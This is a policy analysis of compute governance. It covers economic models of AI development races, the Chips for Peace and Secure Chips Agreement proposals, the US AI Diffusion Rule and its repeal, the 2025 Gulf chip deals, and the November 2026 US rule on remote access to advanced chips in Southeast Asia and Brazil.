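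Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer works better if being safety-conscious means believing that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the developer with that belief is better when the other is sufficiently overconfident, but may not be when their beliefs are similar. A principal would therefore have to know why a developer is cautious, and how much more cautious it is than its rivals, before deciding to subsidise it.

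### Two kinds of concentration

These results concern two kinds of concentration. The first is control over the supply of compute, which gives the principal power over prices, because developers could avoid a tax if they could buy compute elsewhere at the untaxed price. The principal can then use this power to create the second kind, in which fewer developers hold most of the compute. The model supports concentration among developers only when it is extreme, or when θ and the developers' attitudes are suitable.

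The principal in the model also never sets a safety rule. It cannot offer a discount on condition that a developer tests its systems, and Jensen and colleagues leave such contracts to future work. Their results therefore show only whether the price of compute changes behaviour by itself, whereas real export terms are also meant to enforce rules.

Later models give more support to having fewer developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to lose from success, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. More resources per firm always speed up development, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on whether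 the number of firms is above or below this critical number. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates rules about safety spending from rules about speed. In an illustrative scenario with three companies racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Requiring each company to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety reduces this to 53.6 per cent, whereas a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, reduces it to 4.1 per cent. The starting risk is an assumption, so the comparison between the two rules is more informative than the exact percentages. It suggests that a state with control over compute should care about the total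 amount used for capability research, and that a safety quota alone would leave most of the race intact.

### Suppliers with other aims and buyers with other options

Jensen and colleagues assume that the principal wants safety, but real suppliers also want profit or power. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model to competing firms. The seller may invest too little in safety because the firms keep some of the benefit. A legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and may drive the seller out of the market. The paper covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad legal advice, and its results may not apply to catastrophes, which would hurt the seller too.

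Governments can have similar motives. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) describes models in which a hegemon uses its ability to hurt others more than itself through sanctions to extract payments from them. A principal with these motives would set the price of compute at whatever level brought in the most money or concessions, and any gain in safety would be incidental.

Jensen and colleagues also assume that developers cannot enter or leave the race or find another supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports on a game-theoretic model of export controls by Jiho Yoon and colleagues that drops the assumption about suppliers. Yoon and colleagues find that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. The most effective controls lie in between and impose costs that the regulated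 firms can manage. Sastry and colleagues likewise argue, without a formal model, that denying compute strengthens the incentive to build a separate supply chain, which would weaken any later attempt to govern AI through chips.

This matters most when θ is high. Under the pricing model, compute should then be expensive for everyone, but a high price also makes an alternative more attractive. A principal could succeed for several years and then lose influence over the developers that had reacted most strongly.

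### When the players are states

Bankruptcy or a court order can stop a company from racing, but a state can decide to race whatever the consequences. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) therefore treat states as the players and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, lets a leading state offer technology as well as withhold it. The lagging state agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When winning the race is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large, because a lagging state that is close behind would rather race and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share.

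The leader keeps its side of the bargain because the laggard can resume racing. If the leader simply paid the laggard to stay out, it could stop paying once its lead was safe, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse. In the compliance condition, by contrast, a good alternative makes a dependent state less likely to obey. The two results are compatible because a state with no alternative is easy to command but has no reason to trust a long-term bargain. Extreme concentration might therefore produce quick obedience but few lasting agreements.

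*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or accept a moratorium. The country that loses a safe race still gets something, and the less it loses by coming second, the weaker its reason to race. On this view, a dominant state could make restraint easier by promising not to exploit its victory, if its rival believed the promise.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) contains the model most favourable to concentrated compute. Two states, one six months ahead of the other, pause the development of more capable AI, and each might secretly resume. If only the follower resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it loses the benefit of copying as the gap closes and has to rely on its own research. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.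 In Gan's example, neither state would pay for enough monitoring once the time to respond fell below 6.9 months. A compute lead can therefore determine whether an agreement holds.

The advantage shrinks during the pause if both states keep adding chips. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, and the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these times are not forecasts, but cheaper monitoring would extend an agreement under other payoffs too. According to Gan, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows a similar problem in a model of two firms, which find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can conceal what their systems can do.

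## Chips in exchange for rules: the Chips for Peace proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule

Jensen and colleagues did not model a contract under which a supplier sells compute only to buyers who follow a safety rule. Policy researchers have proposed such contracts between states. One proposal, Chips for Peace, came out in July 2024, and no government has adopted it. Six months later the United States issued an export regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which relied on the same control over chips but set quite different conditions for access to them.

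### Chips for Peace step by step

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe's premise is that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI supply chain. Together they could refuse chips and data centres to states that break an agreement.

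Members would first commit to regulating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) on their own territory, to a common standard. Governments would find frontier developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing. Before each model's release, developers or regulators would test it for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Clear rules would determine whether a developer could release a model with such abilities, and with what safeguards. The agreement would not cover other models.

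The states that gain most from AI would also have to share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, support for building local expertise and infrastructure, and cash. He wants the recipients to take the lead in deciding which benefits would be attractive. These benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation and give them a reason to regard the agreement as legitimate.

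Finally, members would keep dangerous AI away from non-members, because a state outside the agreement could otherwise attract developers with lax rules. They would require developers to protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and would restrict exports of advanced chips. They might later extend the restrictions to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of risky models. O'Keefe suggests starting with something like COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War, and adding procedures that restrain the most powerful members from acting alone.

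O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, so under Chips for Peace the body would publish standards and members would turn them into national law. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Influential members, such as the United States, would add their own intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. A state that failed these checks would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to frontier chips and models.

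O'Keefe acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, nuclear inspectors took decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows whether members could verify an AI agreement at an acceptable cost. The plan works best if private companies develop most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that develops AI itself, or that sees a company as a national champion, will be tempted to enforce the rules leniently. Arms control bodies have often been short of money, and the body overseeing this agreement would need a lot. If China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, the agreement would be much weaker without China as a member.

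### A version modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies on the same leverage. A country could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if it complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Belfield borrows this condition from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards.

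In O'Keefe's plan, the international body's experts, the other members and influential states such as the United States would all check whether a state complies. Belfield relies mainly on the agency to check, so a government could cite a single outside finding when it refused to sell chips. Belfield's agreement has no payments of its own. The agency would promote research and wider access, but a compliant state's main reward would be permission to buy chips. The agreement would cover only the most advanced chips, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

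Belfield's proposal has four phases and uses chips to enforce safety rules only in the last. In the first, chip companies would record every transfer of an advanced chip in a registry. Reports from six of them (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start. In the second, members would add random audits and a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. In the third, they would require security features in the chips themselves. One feature times a chip's reply to a signal to estimate roughly where the chip is. Another stops the chip from working properly unless it receives regular approval. In the fourth, members would withhold chips from states outside the safety regime. A coalition that cared mainly about keeping chips from China could stop after the third phase.

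Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and training methods that need less compute, and that big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Belfield replies that export controls already create these incentives and that diversion has been small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, which undermines the claim about diversion. Belfield's better argument is that chips go out of date quickly, so a state that stockpiled them would still fall behind within a few years.

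### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Most of it was due to apply from 15 May. In the rule's preamble, BIS cited dangers including cyberattacks, mass surveillance, stronger foreign militaries and easier access to weapons of mass destruction (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

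BIS (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed or tightened the requirement for three groups:

- Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy without a licence once they had certified that they would not pass the chips on.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as Macau. BIS would normally refuse a licence, and the same applied to their companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.
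- All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. BIS would normally approve exports up to a national cap and refuse them beyond it.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. In *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the law firm Perkins Coie equated the national cap of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that rate, the limits for the middle group were as follows:

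| Who could receive the chips | Limit (million TPP) | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| One country whose government had given assurances to Washington | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
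| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The last three rows cover data-centre companies that BIS had approved in advance. Their chips did not count towards the national cap, so a single approved company could have held over six times as many chips as all the ordinary buyers in its country combined. It needed separate approval for each country, and if its headquarters were in the middle group, its government also needed an arrangement with the United States.

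Companies from the 18 allies or the United States could apply for a universal approval, which covered data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, they could keep no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

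Approved operators had to meet the security standard that the US government applies to its own most sensitive cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Their server rooms could have no windows and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. Operators also had to vet staff, avoid advanced Chinese chips, report their chip holdings twice a year, and let BIS inspect their records and sites. A company that applied for a national approval had to list its customers and show that it could tell whether chips had left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. BIS could punish a breach by withdrawing an approval in one country or worldwide.

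BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. A developer needed a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. BIS would normally refuse if the recipient had its headquarters outside the favoured countries. Approved operators could not train such models in middle-group countries without permission, though they could adapt existing ones using up to 25 per cent of the original training compute. Approved operators also had to keep controlled weights on separate devices and limit how fast data could leave through every connection, to stop anyone copying the weights out.

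### Few of these were safety rules

BIS did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an accident or show that people could control a system. Most of the conditions also varied by nationality. The national caps depended on where a buyer was based, and the bans on Chinese ownership and equipment applied only to certain countries.

The protections for weights serve safety only in part. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, so good security makes dangerous misuse less likely whoever the thief is. O'Keefe's plan contains similar requirements for that reason. But an American developer that kept its model at home and sought no approval did not have to meet these standards, although its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen.

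BIS also made approved operators responsible for preventing uses that enabled human rights abuses, such as unlawful surveillance. This requirement governed how the chips were used and applied to operators of every nationality. It comes closest to a safety rule against misuse, but it did not address accidents or loss of control.

Two exemptions suggest that BIS was mainly concerned with keeping an American lead. Developers could publish any model's weights worldwide, and a model was no longer controlled once its training compute was less than the amount needed to match the best published model. Publishing a similar model does not make a dangerous one safer. However, American export law has long exempted published information, so BIS may have had little choice about the first exemption.

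The rule would still have helped a government that later wanted to enforce safety rules. Chip reports, customer lists and inspections would have shown where the large clusters were and who used them, information that O'Keefe's plan also requires. BIS could have added a testing requirement to the same approvals.

### Partners and companies object

The favoured list included ten European Union member states and left the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle group. On the day BIS released the rule, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners responsible for technology and trade, expressed concern about the limits on some members and their companies. They argued that the United States would benefit from letting the whole EU buy without limits, because the EU was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

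Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) report in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that Israel and India also complained about their exclusion from the favoured group. They thought the complaints were reasonable. Israel, Switzerland, Poland and the rest of the EU posed little risk of smuggling and were important markets for American cloud companies. India was likely to reach its cap quickly because of its size. BIS had also not explained how a country could move from the middle group to the favoured one, which made the ranking look permanent.

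Companies objected to the paperwork and the lost sales. Oracle wanted the government to "flood the zone" with American technology, which meant exporting it with few restrictions. One fear was that Chinese suppliers would win customers American companies could not serve.

### From announcement to formal repeal

BIS dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Kharon, a risk research company, reported that BIS cited "burdensome" requirements. In its press release, BIS also argued that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Commerce called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that it wanted to keep the United States dominant in AI, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

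Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had argued a few days earlier for repairing the rule. They wanted a larger favoured group, a clearer way to join it and more chips for India. But they also wanted to cut the limit on sales without a licence from 1,700 chips per buyer to about 300, so that smugglers could not build up a large stock through shell companies.

They also warned that smuggling would move whenever Washington restricted a new set of countries. Smuggling had already appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia. The November 2026 regulation added licence requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, which is consistent with that warning.

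Another alternative was to bargain with each government separately. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, suggested that new restrictions might be used this way in trade talks. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubted that the Commerce and State Departments had enough staff to handle separate negotiations well. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

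The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its announcement about not enforcing it to Congress, because the announcement was itself a rule.

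BIS finally rescinded the rule in November, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and confirmed that it had never enforced it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS kept two parts: an exemption for chip manufacturing and a worldwide claim of jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS dropped the control on model weights.

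### Evidence from a rule that never ran

No company ever had to meet these terms, no country reached its cap and no operator lost an approval, so we can't learn from the episode whether dependent states would have complied, cheated or found other suppliers. Governments' complaints aren't evidence that they were turning to other suppliers, because complaining is easy and they had little time in those four months to do anything else.

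The AI Diffusion Rule is better evidence of what the United States wanted than of what it could have obtained. BIS had enormous leverage over the middle group of countries and used it to make demands as detailed as the design of a server room, but it did not ask for safety tests. One regulation can't settle whether another administration or agency would choose differently, particularly since BIS's job is to control exports.

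The way the rule ended also shows how weakly the United States had bound itself. Commerce needed only a press release to stop enforcing it, and GAO's objection came a year later. A middle-group government that had made concessions in January 2025 to double its cap would have made them for nothing, because by May the cap was gone for everybody. When BIS published the rule, the list of countries that had given such assurances was empty. A government that remembers how the rule ended has reason to wait before making the next bargain.

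The effect of other states' objections is harder to judge. Partner states and American companies protested at the same time, and the new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's policy. The official reasons included both diplomatic relations and American innovation, so they do not show how much each mattered.

### Would shared benefits and limits on the strongest win acceptance?

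O'Keefe expects states to accept an international order based on denying chips if they share in its benefits and if procedures restrain its strongest members. The Diffusion Rule is only an indirect test of this, because it included very little benefit-sharing and very few such restraints.

The AI Diffusion Rule's main reward for countries that made promises to Washington was a doubling of their cap, from 50,000 chips to 100,000. This gave Washington influence only over countries that expected to reach the cap. A country that wanted 30,000 chips could have bought them all without promising anything, so a higher cap would not have helped it. A country that wanted 200,000 would have gained 50,000 chips from the same promise. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that 50,000 chips would cover much of the commercial use in most countries. The offer would therefore have had little effect on most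 of the middle group, whereas the cash or subsidised models in O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal could attract small states too.

The complaints about the Diffusion Rule were mainly about rank and access. Israel, India and the European commissioners wanted the same treatment as the closest allies, which suggests that rich or powerful partners care more about equal standing than about a share of the proceeds. O'Keefe's plan does better here because a state could join by following the rules, while BIS sorted countries mainly by their relationship with the United States and gave them no clear way to move up.

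O'Keefe recognises that benefit sharing has its own problem. If members give a state chips or model weights, the state can leave the agreement and keep them. Members could instead run the models on their own machines and offer access, but the recipient would then depend on a supplier that could cut it off immediately. Cash and training are more secure for the recipient because donors can't take them back later, but they also give donors less leverage afterwards.

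This makes limits on the strongest members more important, but those limits are the least developed part of the plan. O'Keefe mentions procedures to check unilateral action but does not say what they would be. The main penalty, losing frontier chips and models, would do little to the United States, which designs most of the chips and hosts the leading developers. The Netherlands and Taiwan control chokepoints of their own, but both depend on the United States for defence. Belfield's certifying agency would have the same difficulty, because it could publish a finding against the United States but would need members to act on it.

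BIS did include a small reciprocal promise. Approved operators could sell foreign customers the use of AI models, and BIS would restrict this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. A safety agreement could likewise tie every limit on a member's laboratories to an equal limit on American ones. Outsiders could easily check that the limits matched by comparing two sets of published rules, but the agreement would still depend on the United States to enforce the limits on its own laboratories.

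## Buyers of American chips: the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Brazil

In May 2025 the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, an attempt to set chip limits for the whole world at once, and began to deal with buyers separately. It negotiated with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Both groups wanted the same chips, so any difference in how they behaved must come from something other than the chips they wanted.

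### What the Gulf states promised

President Trump announced the two Gulf deals on a visit to the region in May 2025. According to CNAS, the Emirati deal included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Each year's supply would be ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country's ordinary buyers over three years. Reuters reported at the time that a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies working there. The Saudi deal consisted of contracts between companies, worth over $80 billion in cross-border AI investment, and set no chip quota.

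In return for American chips, the Emirati government promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, according to the US Commerce Department's announcement. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to the American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

The companies themselves set most of the limits on Chinese technology. At the end of 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that the American and Emirati governments backed. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, has also said it will not buy equipment from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips.

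### What they received, and when

The chips came slowly, and the two sides were still working out the security measures when CNAS described the deals in July 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 and Humain, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was about a third of what the May deal had promised it for a single year.

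On 10 July 2026 Commerce moved the Emirates into a group of trusted countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The Emirati government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips, and neither do eight American companies with operations in the Emirates, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The Emirates are the group's first Arab member and the only member that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

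Saudi Arabia is not in the group. The November 2026 regulation restored older licence requirements for a set of countries that includes it, so Saudi buyers still have to apply for licences.

Construction has been slower than the announcements suggested. In October 2026 G42 expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, its planned one-gigawatt cluster inside the Abu Dhabi campus, to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Those 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity. The region's plans also depend heavily on Nvidia, which lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

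### What the Emirates were rewarded for

Commerce justified the July decision mostly with reasons unrelated to chips. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, the size of US-Emirati trade, and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the decision as a reward for military help.

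This somewhat resembles Lake's bargain, since a country under American military protection got better terms than most buyers. But Lake expects subordinates to obey in return for order, whereas the Emirates received chips in return for help in a war. Formal alliance did not predict good terms either. The United States designates both Thailand and Brazil as major non-NATO allies, and both ended up on the November list.

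Senator Elizabeth Warren offered a less flattering explanation, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX is a state-backed investment company that Commerce also promised to treat favourably. Commerce did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment. Warren's claim doesn't show that the stake influenced the decision, but a foreign government seeking the same treatment would have to consider that possibility.

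The decision also weakened American leverage somewhat. Licensing gave Commerce regular chances to refuse, and a former department official told Reuters that there would be no more room for debate inside the administration over companies like G42. Commerce can still reverse the change, but only openly, by amending a regulation. The Emirates can now be more confident of keeping their access if they comply (a lower q in the compliance condition), which should make compliance more worthwhile. But the chance of losing access after a breach (p) may have fallen as well.

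### Was any Gulf term a safety rule?

Almost all of the terms depend on which countries are involved. Protection against diversion is meant to keep chips from China. The promise to finance American data centres is commercial, and the ban on Huawei equipment names a Chinese company.

The closest thing to a safety rule is the agreement that accompanied Microsoft's investment in G42. Microsoft said the agreement covered responsible AI as well as security and trade law. G42 also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and in February 2025 it published a framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities. These commitments do pass the nationality test, because Google and OpenAI made the same ones. But G42's access to chips did not depend on them, and Commerce did not mention them among its reasons in July 2026.

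I think the absence of a clause obliging G42 to follow its own testing policy is fairly strong evidence about what Washington wanted. G42 had already written the policy, so it could have accepted the clause easily, and the United States had more leverage over it than over almost any other AI developer. One excuse is that G42 was not training frontier models in 2025, so the clause would have covered little. That excuse gets weaker as the Abu Dhabi campus grows.

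### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. BIS administers the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) It was an interim final rule, so it applied at once and the public could comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

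Its main provisions depend on who is receiving the chips or the compute:

| Who | What changed |
|---|---|
| A company in one of the five countries whose ultimate parent is American | It needs no licence for advanced chips, provided that the supplier reports the transaction |
| Any other company in the five countries | The supplier needs a licence |
| An overseas data centre that rents a lot of compute to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo | The supplier needs a licence, and so does the data centre if it takes on such customers later |
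| A government that tolerates evasion | It risks import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the export control system |

The control on rented compute is the bigger change in the law. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, a position it repeated in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in a third country. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai AI company had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced chips in a data centre in Jakarta.

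A licence is now required when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to such companies, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS adds together data centres that work as a single network, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading customers across linked sites. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above this level has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shop or social media app shows its users, are exempt.

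BIS justified these provisions by citing the danger that advanced models could help hostile states with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Some of these are safety concerns in the ordinary sense, but the provisions impose a security condition and don't require anyone to test a model. A company from an embargoed country needs a licensed supplier even if it tests its models carefully, while a company from elsewhere can rent as much compute as it likes, even if it is careless.

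The threats against governments also go beyond chips to include import restrictions, which matter to Malaysia and Thailand because both sell a lot of electronics to the United States. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS did not say how a country could get off the list.

### How many chips go astray

BIS described the five countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for this. BIS also gave no figure for how much remote access it wanted to stop, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

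Nobody counts diverted chips directly, so outsiders estimate diversion in two main ways. The first is to add up documented cases. The Financial Times did this in July 2025, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. This method gives a minimum, because smugglers try not to leave records. The second is to compare totals, such as the number of chips sold into a region and the number its known data centres could hold, and attribute part of the gap to diversion. This can capture undocumented cases, but it may also count chips sitting in warehouses as diverted.

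The estimates therefore have wide ranges. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of Epoch AI's range through 2025 is more than five times the bottom. Its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents may be consistent with the 450,000 chips that Tavenner cites, because one recent chip can equal several H100s.

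A single company could change these figures substantially. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At an illustrative price of $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, twice the median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating the company, and nobody has publicly established how many of its chips left the region. The rule came out about a week after the case made headlines, but BIS did not name Megaspeed as a reason for it.

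### Who does the checking

BIS is a small agency for this job. In 2025 it had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia, a region where Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects. Its worldwide budget that year was about $190 million, which Congress raised to roughly $235 million for 2026.

Licences shift some of the work onto companies, because an exporter has to find out who its customer is before it can ship. The control on rented compute is harder to enforce, because a data centre's customers change while its chips stay in place, and the operator has to trace who ultimately owns each customer. BIS would need to check these findings for years after the sale.

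BIS has also had trouble making its own rules clear. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. Chinese companies may have been buying without one for 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), though Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's November claims about the legality of earlier data centre contracts could be challenged. A company that wants to comply can't be sure it has if officials and lawyers disagree about what was allowed last year.

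### Singapore's response

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said on 17 November that the government was studying the rule and wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Officials were still discussing the rule's scope with Washington. Teo did not criticize the rule and stressed that the two countries cooperate in many other areas.

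In February 2025 a minister told Singapore's parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to be open about their business. That month Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, alleging that they had lied to the suppliers about who would use them. The government can therefore use its own law to punish much of the conduct that Washington cares about, without accepting a duty to enforce American controls.

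Its Ministry of Home Affairs also complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly in a case involving the American server company Super Micro. Such help matters for enforcement because the evidence about a diverted shipment is usually split between the seller's country and the countries the goods pass through.

Singapore has been pursuing safety rules on its own initiative. Teo described a recent call with Norway and Finland about practical steps such as reporting AI safety incidents, and suggested that a "coalition of the willing" should take the idea as far as it could. None of the three countries controls much compute. Their effort, which has not yet produced a rule, is closer to what Snidal describes, where a small group of middle powers supplies a public good, than to anything the United States has asked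 of chip buyers.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had tried to pre-empt American controls. In July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, the Malaysian trade ministry began to require a permit for any export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The timing suggests that the threat of restrictions prompted the rule. Malaysia still appeared on the November 2026 list.

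Malaysia's first reaction was to comply. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should follow the new rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose. Johari asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the status of data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His ministry would notify all 117 approved projects once it had an official answer (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A day later his deputy announced a review of past shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments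 for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

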